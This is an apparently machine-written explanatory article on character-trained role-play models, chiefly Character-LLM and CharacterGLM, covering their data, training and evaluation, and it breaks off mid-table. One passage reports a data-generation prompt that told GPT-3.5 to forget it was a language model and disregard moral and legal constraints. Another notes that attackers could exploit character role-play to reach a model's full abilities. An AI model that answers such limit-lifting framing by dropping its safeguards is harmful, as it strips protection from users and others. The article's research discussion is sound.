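# Character-trained role-play models: how Character-LLM, CharacterGLM and their successors are built and what they are for

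## Three ways to make a language model play a character

A role-play model is a language model trained further to answer as a character instead of as a general assistant. The character may be a historical person such as Beethoven, a fictional one such as Hermione Granger, or someone a user has made up. Two early examples, both from 2023, are Character-LLM, from Fudan University in Shanghai, and CharacterGLM, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and several partners. Their developers were responding to the complaint that general assistants play characters badly when told to do so.

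### What an assistant learns, and why it acts poorly

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, throughout an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The model learns a good deal about Beethoven this way, because people have written so much about him. It is still not much use in conversation, because it may continue a question with another plausible question. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning, to produce the familiar assistant.

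The habits that make a good assistant get in the way of playing a character. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks the model to play an enemy, a part it plays worse the more helpful it is. *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that assistants learn largely from short exchanges about tasks, which do not resemble everyday conversation. Assistants also have knowledge and skills that would be wrong for a character, such as the ability to write Python when playing Beethoven. Researchers use the term "character hallucination" for answers that show knowledge or skills the character could not have.

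Recent tests of general models show the same conflict. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prompted leading models to play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Average fidelity fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall was between flawed but well-meaning characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), so the models struggled with selfishness even without outright malice. Yi and colleagues attribute the fall to safety training, and the models with the most safety training did particularly badly. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in many other ways. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, cast as the antagonist in a game, broke character under pressure from simulated players.

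### Describing, retrieving, training

Suppose a user asks a model playing Beethoven about his parents. His father, Johann, was a musician who taught him harshly from the age of five, often until the boy cried. A developer has three ways to get these facts into the model's answer.

The simplest way to make a model play a character, such as Beethoven, is to describe him in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt contains an instruction to speak as Beethoven and a character profile covering his identity, history, relationships and manner of speaking. It may also include sample lines for the model to imitate. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) calls this the predominant approach. It is attractive because it needs no training, so the model's weights don't change, and a new character takes only a new description.

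*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) put the question to three models prompted in this way. ChatGPT described a harsh and demanding father who recognised his son's talent, in words close to Wikipedia's. Alpaca, a much smaller model, described a father who always encouraged him and was a great inspiration. Vicuna, the same size as Alpaca, got the father's name wrong and made him less involved in the boy's musical education than the mother. So a prompt can be enough if the model is strong. Even a strong model may not stay in character, however, since *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports that characters built from a simple role prompt tend to break over many turns or when the scene changes.

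Retrieval keeps the facts in a store outside the model. A developer cuts a biography or a set of letters into passages. When the user asks about the parents, a search step compares the question with the passages and adds the best matches to the prompt, perhaps including the one about the lessons and the tears, before the model answers. Shao and colleagues did not try this with their Beethoven, but Wang and colleagues describe one such system, CHARMAP, which selects the stored memories relevant to the current situation. It made models noticeably better at predicting what characters in novels would decide.

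A search can miss the passage that matters, and it gives the model only fragments of the source text. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that newer models can take in a whole novel at once, which reduces the need to search. Retrieved facts also do little to help the model match the character's voice unless the store includes samples of the character's speech.

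Fine-tuning changes the model itself. To make a model play Beethoven, Shao and colleagues trained it on scenes, short scripts of speech and thought in which he takes part. In one, his father Johann tells him to practise harder and holds up Leopold Mozart's children as an example, a tutor gets him out of bed to play, and he wonders whether any of this is for his own benefit. After training the model on about 1,600 scenes, they asked it about Beethoven's parents, with no biography in the prompt. It described his father as "a harsh and abusive man who beat me when I made mistakes".

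That is the most vivid of the four answers, but part of it is false. The model trained to play Beethoven also describes his mother working as a seamstress in Vienna and helping him through his early years there. She actually died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Training got the model to describe his harsh father, but it did not stop the model from inventing other details.

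The fairest comparison is among the small models, Alpaca, Vicuna and the trained Beethoven, because all three derive from LLaMA 7B. Of these, only the trained Beethoven got the father right. All the models, including ChatGPT, are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their answers are more useful for illustrating how the methods work than for predicting what a current model would do. A developer can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model and giving it a profile and a store of passages.

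### Which words count in training

Supervised fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on example texts, so that it learns to produce text like them. The procedure is next-token prediction again, with one change. Each example has a prompt and a response, and by convention only the response counts towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a prompt *p* and a response of *n* tokens, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the loss is

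$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(r_j \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token, given everything before it. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

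In training on a conversation, only the text that the model should learn to produce counts towards the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the model should learn to generate the assistant's reply, while predicting the user's question wastes effort and can lead it to memorise prompts. In the scene with Johann, only Beethoven's thoughts and speech count. The background and the father's lines stay in the model's input because Beethoven has to react to them. If the father's lines also counted, the model would learn to play the father too.

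The convention is not clearly the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, using five base models and three datasets. The conventional setting did not give the best average score for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. A low to moderate weight on the prompt, with a moderate to high weight on the response, usually did better. Relative gains averaged about 6.5 per cent and ranged from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The benchmarks measured general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, so whether role-play would also improve is an open question.

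### Synthetic data and the LLM judge

Fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands of examples, but many conversations, such as Beethoven's with his father, were never written down. Most developers therefore use synthetic data, which is training text written by a language model. Shao and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, write all of their scenes from Wikipedia biographies. Chen and colleagues list 18 datasets of established characters in *From Persona to Personalization*, and 15 of them contain dialogue from a language model. Developers can instead extract dialogue from novels and scripts, which leaves out much of the context, or pay people to play the characters, which costs more.

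The model that writes synthetic dialogue limits its quality. The dialogue stays closer to the character when the model works from a source text. Without one, Chen and colleagues note, the dialogue often needs filtering. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write some of their Chinese dialogues and found that the characters sounded too formal, so they paid workers to rewrite the lines as ordinary speech.

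Testing also takes a lot of labour. A human judge of a simulated Spartacus would have to know a fair amount about Spartacus and read hundreds of answers. Researchers often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that scores another model's answers. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the character's profile, an interview and one criterion at a time, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 7. The five criteria were memory, personality, values, avoiding hallucination, and stability over a long interview. For their villains, Yi and colleagues had the judge look for inconsistencies and rate each from 1 to 5. A formula then took points off a starting score of 5 and added a small bonus for longer dialogues.

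An LLM judge is inexpensive and applies the same instructions every time, but its scores need careful interpretation. In the *Character-LLM* tests, GPT-3.5 wrote the training scenes, was one of the models tested (as ChatGPT), and scored the answers. If it gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, the results will be biased. A judge that works from a short profile may also miss an invented detail, such as the seamstress in Vienna, if the profile doesn't cover it.

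### From a few facts to a whole person

Attempts to give chatbots a stable personality predate character-trained models. In 1966, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist using keyword rules and sentence templates. Neural chatbots of the 2010s learned from the conversations of many speakers at once and contradicted themselves. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and Brockett, 2016) introduced a model that learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each speaker, which made its replies more consistent. But people could not read these vectors or write them by hand.

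*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) describes characters in plain sentences. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. One persona is an artist with four children who recently got a cat and loves *Game of Thrones*. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing one of these personas, and produced 10,907 dialogues for training. This approach became known as persona-based dialogue. A Beethoven persona in this format might have one sentence saying that his father taught him music, and nothing about what the lessons were like. Zhou and colleagues object that a handful of facts does not give a character a style or a history.

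By 2023, general models could play a fuller character from a prompt. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town similar to *The Sims*, where ChatGPT ran 25 characters, each with its own persona and memory. The characters kept daily routines, gossiped and formed relationships (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Shao and colleagues started from this work, but thought that prompting could reproduce only an average person's day, not a particular person's inner life.

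Character.AI was the commercial service to match. Two developers of Google's LaMDA chatbot founded the company, and it opened to the public in September 2022, letting users create characters and talk to them. Within three months, users had created more than 350,000 characters. The company had trained its own models from scratch and kept them closed, and Zhou and colleagues say their open release was meant to fill the gap this left. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Character.AI later said that many more pre-trained models had become available and that it would make greater use of these outside models alongside its own.

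### Whose character, and how many

All the systems described so far use identity methods, which try to reproduce a particular person with a biography, knowledge and a voice. Trait methods raise or lower a general disposition, such as extraversion or warmth, without supplying a life story. A trait method could make a model as short-tempered as Beethoven without teaching it anything about his family. *Open Character Training* uses a trait method to fine-tune models to be humorous, deeply caring or even malevolent.

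Identity methods divide again by how many characters one model can play. *Character-LLM* (2023) trains a separate model for each fixed character, and its code repository offers nine, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. Each was trained only on its own character's scenes, so that the Newton model would not pick up Caesar's knowledge. The user doesn't need to supply a biography, only a short prompt that names the character, the place and the situation. Adding a character requires another set of scenes, another training run, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, and storage for another full model. Later work reduced these requirements with adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged.

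CharacterGLM is customisable. Its training examples put a character's profile before a dialogue in which that character speaks, and they cover many different characters. The model learns to play the character a profile describes, so a user can write a new profile and start talking at once. In effect, this is prompting with a model trained to follow character profiles. The drawback is that the character depends on the profile. If the profile leaves out Johann, the model has to rely on whatever it learned about Beethoven elsewhere, and for a character the user has just invented, it has no other information to use.

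## Character-LLM and training on synthetic memories

*Character-LLM*, which Shao and colleagues presented at EMNLP in December 2023, builds on the idea that people's experiences partly shape their character. A description of Beethoven in a prompt leaves out most of the experiences that shaped him, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write scenes from his life, most of which it had to invent. They then fine-tuned a small model on the scenes as if they were its own memories. They call the writing "experience reconstruction" and the training "experience upload".

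### From an encyclopaedia article to a script

Shao and colleagues use the character's Wikipedia article as the profile. They split it into chunks that each cover one period of the person's life, and ask GPT-3.5 to outline 20 scenes for each chunk. Each outline includes a type (chat, debate, discussion or speech), a place and a short background. They then prompt GPT-3.5 separately for each scene to write it out as a full script.

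One chunk of Beethoven's article describes his early music lessons, which reduced him to tears. One teacher, Tobias Pfeiffer, had insomnia, and the boy was sometimes dragged from his bed to the keyboard for late-night lessons. The training example based on this chunk is set at "Beethoven's home", and its background repeats the paragraph almost word for word.

The script has nine turns. Johann tells his son to practise harder, and Pfeiffer orders him out of bed. Two other teachers are kinder. Franz Rovantini, who taught Beethoven the violin, praises his talent, and Franz Anton Ries, the concertmaster at court, predicts that he will be a great musician. Between these speeches Beethoven thinks about how tired he is and how his father keeps comparing him with other children. At the end he hopes to play one day without his father pushing him.

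All five of Beethoven's turns in this scene are private thoughts. Shao and colleagues let the main character think or speak but let everyone else only speak, which keeps each scene in one person's point of view. They also told GPT-3.5 to work as a professional scriptwriter, forget that it was a language model and disregard moral and legal constraints. They don't explain this wording, but a polite and cautious assistant would write a villain like Voldemort badly. They asked for at least 1,200 words per scene but got about 475 on average, spread over 13 turns.

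GPT-3.5 took the teachers, the tears and the late-night lessons from the article, but it made up the thoughts and the staging, which puts four teachers in one continuous scene. The thoughts sound like those of a modern child, who wants to be "a normal child sometimes" and to enjoy "expressing myself".

In other scenes GPT-3.5 made up whole events. In one, Beethoven and Haydn, his teacher in Vienna, argue about how to play a piece until Haydn hears him play and calls him a true genius. In a scene for the Hermione Granger model, Hermione makes a bargain with Voldemort that is not in the novel. After he catches her and Harry Potter, she talks him into letting them go by offering to lead him to a Horcrux, one of the objects in which he has hidden parts of his soul.

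Shao and colleagues argue that basing each scene on the profile keeps GPT-3.5 from inventing things. That may be true of the people and places, but GPT-3.5 wrote so much text that it must have invented a great deal. The nine characters have between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes each, and the average is about 1,600 scenes and 754,000 words. Beethoven's scenes come to 663,000 words. Even if his Wikipedia article ran to 30,000 words, GPT-3.5 would have written more than 20 words of script for every word of source. The ratio must be higher for Spartacus, who has 646,000 words of scenes even though ancient historians left only a few pages about him.

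### Ten passes over one life

Each character has its own copy of LLaMA 7B, an open model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. Every training example starts with the same instruction to act as the character, followed by the place and the situation. A special marker ends each turn, so the model learns to stop and let the other person speak.

Training took about an hour on eight Nvidia A100s. The program updates the weights after every 64 examples, so one pass (epoch) over 1,600 scenes makes 25 updates, and ten passes make 250.

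Shao and colleagues trained for longer than is usual. Developers normally keep some text out of training and measure how well the model predicts it, often using perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where *L* is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts as well as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Developers usually stop when perplexity on the held-out text starts to rise, because the model is then overfitting, or memorising its training examples at the expense of predicting new text.

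Shao and colleagues kept training even as perplexity rose, because the overfitted models had given better answers in early trials. They then used ten test questions to choose by hand between the copies saved after five and ten passes through the training data. One likely reason the overfitted models answered better is that overfitting makes a model put too much probability on its top predictions, which raises perplexity sharply when they are wrong but does less harm to the ranking of possible next words. The ranking mattered most because the interviews used a low temperature, at which the model nearly always picks one of its top choices.

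Overfitting also suits the purpose, since the developers want the model to recall a particular life. But an overfitted model will memorise any details GPT-3.5 made up in the training scenes too.

### Protective scenes

A model trained on a character's life story can still use knowledge the character wouldn't have. When Shao and colleagues asked a Beethoven model trained only on such scenes how to write quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, in Python, it answered.

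Character-LLM's remedy is the protective scene, in which a stranger tries to trick the character by asking about something they could not know, perhaps an object from another century or a friendship that never existed. The character reacts with confusion, and may also get angry if the real person would have. GPT-3.5 wrote these scenes too. Each character has fewer than 100 of them, which is at most about 6 per cent of Beethoven's training data.

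With these scenes included in training, the Beethoven model replied that he didn't understand what "write a quick sort in Python" meant and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven from a prompt, also said that it didn't know Python, but then compared arranging notes with arranging the elements in a sorting algorithm. Alpaca explained how to do it.

The other answers that Shao and colleagues print are less tidy. All of those below come from their trained models.

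| Character | Topic of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | Writing a quicksort in Python | Doesn't understand, and asks for an explanation |
| Isaac Newton | His last flight | Has never taken a plane, because planes don't exist in his time |
| Spartacus | The car he drove yesterday | It was a chariot with two horses |
| Julius Caesar | The car he drove yesterday | It was a "Quadracycle", fast and reliable but expensive to maintain |
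| Martin Luther King | Encouraging people to use wealth for good | Hold events and discussions, and use social media |

Caesar's vehicle has almost the same name as the Quadricycle, Henry Ford's first car. King's answer is more revealing because nothing in the question was outside his experience. Protective scenes train the model to react to strange questions but give it little practice in keeping modern things out of its answers to ordinary ones.

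### Forgetting or feigning ignorance

Shao and colleagues describe the effect of protective scenes in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write of training the model to forget, but also of the model "pretending to be unaware" of things. Forgetting Python would mean that the knowledge is no longer in the model's weights, whereas pretending would mean that it is still there and the model has learned to respond to certain questions with confusion. Chen and colleagues, who adopted the term "character hallucination" in their survey, mention both possibilities without choosing between them.

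The quicksort example suggests that the model is feigning ignorance. The version trained on Beethoven's life story without protective scenes could still answer the question, so the life story had not erased the knowledge. Adding fewer than 100 protective scenes changed the answer. These scenes make a confused reply more likely when the instruction names Beethoven and a stranger asks about something modern, but nothing in them directly makes Python code less likely in other settings. Newton's answer is also consistent with feigning, because a model needs some knowledge of planes to place them after Newton's time.

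A direct test would be to ask the same model again in a different role. If the Beethoven model could write a quicksort when asked to play a programmer, it would not have forgotten how. Shao and colleagues report no such test, but Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, ran one on six general models that played 40 characters from prompts. They first asked whether the character knew of something from outside their time or world, then asked a factual multiple-choice question about it, where the correct option was to decline to answer. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of the character's knowledge 87 per cent of the time but declined to answer only 45 per cent.

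Han and colleagues then had each model play the contemporary figures it had been asked about, and tested its knowledge again. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 had recognised that its original character shouldn't know the answer but had given the right answer anyway, and it also answered correctly in the new role in 510 of these. That share was at least 78 per cent for five of the six models and about half for the sixth, Qwen3-8B. The result shows that a model can recognise what a character shouldn't know, keep the knowledge and fail to hold it back. It doesn't settle what happened inside the Beethoven model, because none of these models had trained on protective scenes.

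Some real forgetting probably occurs as well. *SHARP* (2024) reports a test of four role-play models and their base models on 200 claims. After fine-tuning, the models retained less knowledge about both the real world and particular fictional worlds. This forgetting is not selective enough to remove a Beethoven character's knowledge of Python while preserving his knowledge of music.

A user chatting with Beethoven may only need the model to feign ignorance convincingly. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) instructs an LLM judge to count it as an error when a character explains that something is beyond their era, because a real person from the past would be puzzled or curious. Newton's reply about planes would fail this test, while Beethoven's reply about Python would pass.

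The difference matters more when someone is trying to make the model break character. Shao and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit character hallucination to reach the full abilities of the underlying model. If the model has only learned to feign ignorance, a question phrased in an unfamiliar way may still elicit the knowledge.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested prompted models on scenes containing facts that the character could not have heard or understood. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang gave each scene a twin with a different hidden fact, then subtracted the rate at which replies named the twin's fact from the rate at which they named the scene's own. Across 11 open-weight models,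 the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear.

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely made this mistake, so current models can play a character who doesn't know something the model knows. But in some models this ability was fragile. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the character description raised the rate from 9 to 68 points. Shao and colleagues trained and tested on very similar formats, so their results can't show whether the protective scenes would still work after a change like this.

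Zhang also found that giving the model only what the character has observed reliably fixes the problem. This works for facts in the prompt, but not for knowledge the model already has from training, such as Python when it is playing Beethoven. Chen and colleagues suggest trying unlearning, a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. DITTO, a later system in which a model writes its own training data, still teaches by example, using questions that one character can answer and another can't.

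Shao and colleagues also see some promise in character hallucination. A Newton who knew modern physics would be less authentic, but he might be more interesting to talk to.

### The interviews

Shao and colleagues tested the nine models by interviewing them. They had ChatGPT write 857 questions, between 82 and 123 for each character, about the character's past, relationships, tastes and views. They removed off-topic questions by hand, but describe doing so for only one character. The model answered each question without seeing the others.

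The longer interviews tested whether a model would drift out of character. ChatGPT played a curious man asking about a topic, such as Beethoven's relationship with Mozart, and followed up when an answer was vague. Shao and colleagues list 50 of these interviews for each character, 450 in all, although elsewhere they mention only 20 topics.

Character-LLM compares its trained models with Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT. These three received a paragraph about the character in their prompts, while the trained models had to rely on what they had learned in training. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on memory, personality, values, avoiding hallucination and stability.

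The trained models scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna on every dimension except values. Overall, after only an hour of training, they came close to ChatGPT, a much larger model. Shao and colleagues also found the models' answers more vivid and richer in specific experiences.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the trained models scored poorly on values because their answers were shorter and gave the judge less evidence. If so, length may have affected the other scores too.

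The scenes may be another reason. GPT-3.5 wrote all the characters' thoughts, and some views typical of its output seem to have carried over. In his long interview, the trained Caesar says that women are "equally capable of leadership" and recommends diplomacy and cooperation. He also says he chose to stay unmarried for the good of Rome, although the real Caesar was married to Calpurnia throughout his affair with Cleopatra. The trained Voldemort names *The Wizard of Oz* as his favourite film because it reminds him of his own journey to find his true home. But when asked about dissent in his inner circle, Caesar says that he eliminates anyone who opposes him.

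### One model in every role

Character-LLM used GPT-3.5 at nearly every stage. The model wrote the scenes and the interview questions, conducted the long interviews and scored the answers. It was also, as ChatGPT, one of the models evaluated.

The judge's possible bias towards text like its own is less of a concern in the comparison with Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca had trained on answers from a close relative of GPT-3.5 and Vicuna on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so all the small models wrote somewhat like the judge. The near tie with ChatGPT is harder to interpret, because the judge was scoring its own answers against those of a model trained on its scripts. A bias towards its own style could have helped either side.

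The scoring instructions cause a more definite problem. For memory, Shao and colleagues had the judge compare each answer with the character's profile and check whether it was detailed or generic, adding that "Detailed responses are more factual and contribute positively to the score." But a model trained on hundreds of thousands of words of invented detail will produce many false details, and these instructions reward any that don't contradict the profile.

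The other criteria would not catch it either. To score hallucination, the judge looked for knowledge the character could not have, and Beethoven would know his mother's occupation. To score stability, it checked whether the model stayed in character throughout the interview, so a consistent fiction could score well.

The comparison also doesn't show what made the trained models better, because Shao and colleagues didn't test a LLaMA model trained on the plain Wikipedia text or on scenes without private thoughts. The improvement could come from the thoughts, the dialogue or simply training on a lot of text about one person's life. They support their claim about the protective scenes with examples but don't report how often the scenes work.

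Character-LLM did not use human judges, on the grounds that few people know enough about all nine characters, and it treats close study of individual answers as more important than scores. But several of Caesar's printed answers appear again under the names of Socrates and Cleopatra, apparently through a misprint, so both claim to come from Rome. The paper on Neeko, a later system with a separate adapter for each character, retested Character-LLM and compared the resources the two systems use.

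### The seamstress in Vienna

Shao and colleagues single out the trained Beethoven model's answer about Beethoven's parents for praise. The answer describes his mother as a gentle and loving seamstress in Vienna, but Shao and colleagues don't mention that his real mother died before he settled there.

Beethoven returned to his family's last home in Bonn from his first journey to Vienna to find his mother dying of consumption, and she died there on 17 July 1787, according to Beethoven-Haus Bonn's *Bonn, Wenzelgasse, Wohnung der Familie Beethoven*. In his earliest surviving letter, written about two months later, he called her "such a good, kind mother to me, and indeed my best friend".

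So the model describes her character accurately but gets the facts of her life wrong. A neighbour in Bonn remembered her sewing and knitting at home, as a housewife. The invented job makes the answer touching, and a reader who didn't know the dates would have no reason to doubt it. The invention also removes one of the saddest events of his youth, which a model of his inner life should include.

The seamstress may come from one of the training scenes, or the model may have generated her while answering. Shao and colleagues published their dataset, so anyone can search it for her. In either case, the training gives the model no way to distinguish fact from invention, because sentences from Wikipedia and GPT-3.5 count equally towards the loss.

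The interview about Mozart has worse errors. ChatGPT began by asking how the two men first met, though historians don't know whether they ever did. Protective scenes are meant for questions much like this one. The trained Beethoven accepted the premise and said that his father took him to Vienna as a young boy to study with Mozart, and that he saw Mozart again many years later, as a well-known composer.

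In fact, Beethoven first went to Vienna in 1787, at the age of 16, according to Beethoven-Haus Bonn's *Ludwig van Beethoven, Brief an Joseph von Schaden in Augsburg*. Mozart died in 1791, about a year before Beethoven settled there. In the model's account, Beethoven also wrote piano sonatas 14 to 21 shortly after the meeting and left them to be published after his death. These include the "Moonlight" and the "Waldstein", which he published during his lifetime.

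For Spartacus, the model described his mother as a prophetess of the Maedi tribe, but in Plutarch's account the prophetess is his wife. Plutarch doesn't name his wife, but the model called her Sura, a name from a television series.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a short profile can't represent a whole life, and suggest adding biographies, interviews and historical commentary. With more source text, GPT-3.5 would have less to invent. Some errors would remain, because the trained models also make mistakes about facts that are correct in their training scenes. One of King's scenes correctly dates the March on Washington to 28 August 1963, but the trained King model put the march in 1968 when asked about the role of the Black church.

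## CharacterGLM and training on a large dialogue corpus

Character-LLM trains each model on one person's life. CharacterGLM instead puts that information in the prompt, as a character profile, and trains a model to play whoever the profile describes. This training required conversations with many different characters, so the researchers collected a large Chinese-language corpus called CharacterDial.

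The team came from Tsinghua University, Renmin University, the Tsinghua start-up Lingxin AI, and Zhipu AI, which develops the ChatGLM models. In their November 2023 preprint, Zhou and colleagues start from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that people need love and belonging, and suggest that talking to a suitable character can help meet this need. They treat a long-term connection between user and character as a benefit and don't discuss emotional dependence.

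### What goes into a profile

A CharacterGLM profile consists of attributes, which mostly affect what the character says, and behaviours, which affect how the character says it. There are seven kinds of attribute:

- identity, such as name, age, occupation, home and family
- interests, including dislikes
- viewpoints, meaning values and outlook on life
- experiences, past and present
- achievements, such as awards
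- social relationships, for example with parents, teachers and classmates
- anything else, such as skills

Behaviours include catchphrases, dialect, favourite words and general style. Zhou and colleagues also count personality as a behaviour, such as whether the character is gentle or cold. In a profile of Beethoven, his father would come under relationships, his deafness under experiences and his short temper under behaviours.

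The team wanted the model's characters to be consistent, human-like and engaging. A consistent character keeps the same attributes and behaviours throughout a conversation. A human-like character talks as people naturally talk to each other, and an engaging one keeps the user interested and makes them feel some emotional connection. A character can meet all three aims while getting facts wrong, so the team rated factual correctness separately.

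### Four sources of dialogue

The corpus has four categories of character: celebrities, people from daily life (and their pets), characters from games and other fiction, and "virtual love", which includes stock romantic figures such as the overbearing boss.

Crowdworkers wrote some of the dialogues by role-playing in pairs. One worker chose a familiar character, filled in a profile with help from Baidu's encyclopaedia or Wikipedia, and opened the conversation with a greeting. The other played either someone from the character's world or an ordinary user, and had to try both at some point. Playing both roles matters because a character such as the Monkey King, one of the team's examples, should talk differently to an old companion than to a stranger.

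GPT-4 generated other dialogues by producing a profile for each speaker, then a topic, then the conversation. The prompt had slots for the character's category, gender and relationship to the other speaker, which let the team balance the collection. Crowdworkers then reworded GPT-4's rather bookish Chinese.

Workers also extracted two-person dialogues from novels and scripts by hand. According to Zhou and colleagues, a program would do this badly because a line may depend on events much earlier in the story, other characters join in, and part of the exchange may be a gesture. Someone also has to work out a profile for each speaker. The team used only works that were not in ChatGLM's original training data.

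The remaining dialogues came from people using an early version of the model. These users created their own characters, chatted with them, and edited any disappointing reply until they were satisfied with it. Inspectors checked the dialogues from all four sources and sent weak passages back to be fixed.

The team released 1,034 of the crowdworkers' dialogues, covering 250 characters, but did not give the size of the full corpus. The released dialogues average about 16 exchanges. The characters speak 16,312 lines, or about 65 each, and the average line is 24 Chinese characters long. A model can learn from these dialogues how a profile should affect a conversation, but there is far too little text per character to teach it anyone's life, which is what Character-LLM tried to do.

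### Training on profiles and corrections

To make the training examples, workers first rewrote each profile as a fluent description. Anthropic's Claude 2 then produced more versions by summarising it, paraphrasing it and changing its style. Each version, followed by the same dialogue, became a separate example. Users describe characters differently, so the extra versions should teach the model to follow a profile's content whatever its wording. Zhou and colleagues did not test how much this helped.

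They used these examples to fine-tune ChatGLM models with 6, 12 and 66 billion weights. Only the smallest, CharacterGLM-6B, is available to download. The team offered the others through a paid API, which lets a developer's program send requests to a model on the company's computers.

Next, they added the conversations that users had corrected and fine-tuned the model again. They call this "self-refinement", although it relies on human corrections. Google had used a similar process for its LaMDA chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the reply that the user accepted, but it doesn't use the rejected draft, which would show the model what to avoid.

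### The ratings

Character-LLM used GPT-3.5 to judge its models, while CharacterGLM used human annotators. Ten annotators each created two characters and talked to every model as it played them, for at least 20 turns per conversation. They then rated each model from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for seven of the 13 models. MiniMax is a commercial role-play model from a Chinese company of the same name.

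| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| CharacterGLM-12B | 3.33 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.21 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 |
| ChatGLM2 | 2.64 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.62 |

The largest CharacterGLM came first overall, though GPT-4 kept to the profile better. The small model that anyone can download did much worse, finishing below GPT-3.5. It still beat GPT-3.5 on human-likeness, which suggests that a small model can learn to talk naturally from this kind of training more easily than it can learn to be interesting.

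Training probably helped, because ChatGLM2, a general assistant from the same family, came last. But the team did not test the original ChatGLM models with the same profiles, so the results don't directly show how much training helped or which of the four sources mattered most. Size made a large difference, as the 66B model scored 1.13 points higher than the 6B model.

Twenty characters make a small sample. Suppose that the ratings of a model typically vary by about one point. The standard error of the difference between two averages of 20 ratings is then

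$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.32$$

The lead over GPT-4 is only 0.06, so the two models effectively tied. The lead over GPT-3.5 is 0.72, which chance would rarely produce. (Averages of 20 whole numbers would be multiples of 0.05, and the published ones aren't. They fit 39 ratings per model, which would lower the standard error to about 0.23 and leave both conclusions unchanged.)

Annotators who choose the characters themselves know whom they are judging, but they are likely to choose popular characters who are easy to talk to. The ratings are therefore good evidence of large differences between models playing such characters in Chinese, but weak evidence of how well the models play obscure historical figures. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the annotators knew which model they were talking to.

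The annotators don't seem to have caught many factual errors. Six of the 13 models, including GPT-4 and CharacterGLM-6B, have the same correctness score, 4.87, although a model as small as CharacterGLM-6B is unlikely to get as many facts right as GPT-4.

### Faults in individual replies

The annotators also checked each reply for five faults: stepping out of character, contradiction, repetition, poor quality and lack of information. Zhou and colleagues added up the percentages of replies with each fault and subtracted the percentage that moved the conversation forward. CharacterGLM-66B had the lowest and therefore best score, 15.7, followed by MiniMax with 22.8, GPT-4 with 29.3 and GPT-3.5 with 36.0.

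This formula gives a repeated phrase the same weight as a break in character, such as an ancient poet talking about his phone. GPT-4, the strongest general model, stepped out of character in only 3.5 per cent of its replies, against 8.0 per cent for CharacterGLM-66B and 16.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. It lost to CharacterGLM-66B mainly because it repeated itself in 17.3 per cent of replies, against 5.3 per cent.

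In this analysis, 3.4 per cent of CharacterGLM's replies were uninformative, the second-worst result of the 11 models, yet the team also counts this score as a strength.

### Choosing one reply at a time

In a second test, ten annotators compared two models directly by talking to 24 characters for at least 20 turns. At each turn, they saw a reply from each model and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. If they had no preference, the program picked a reply at random.

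The table shows how often annotators preferred CharacterGLM-66B and how often they preferred its opponent, in per cent. The remaining turns were ties.

| Opponent | Small talk | Interviews | Love scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
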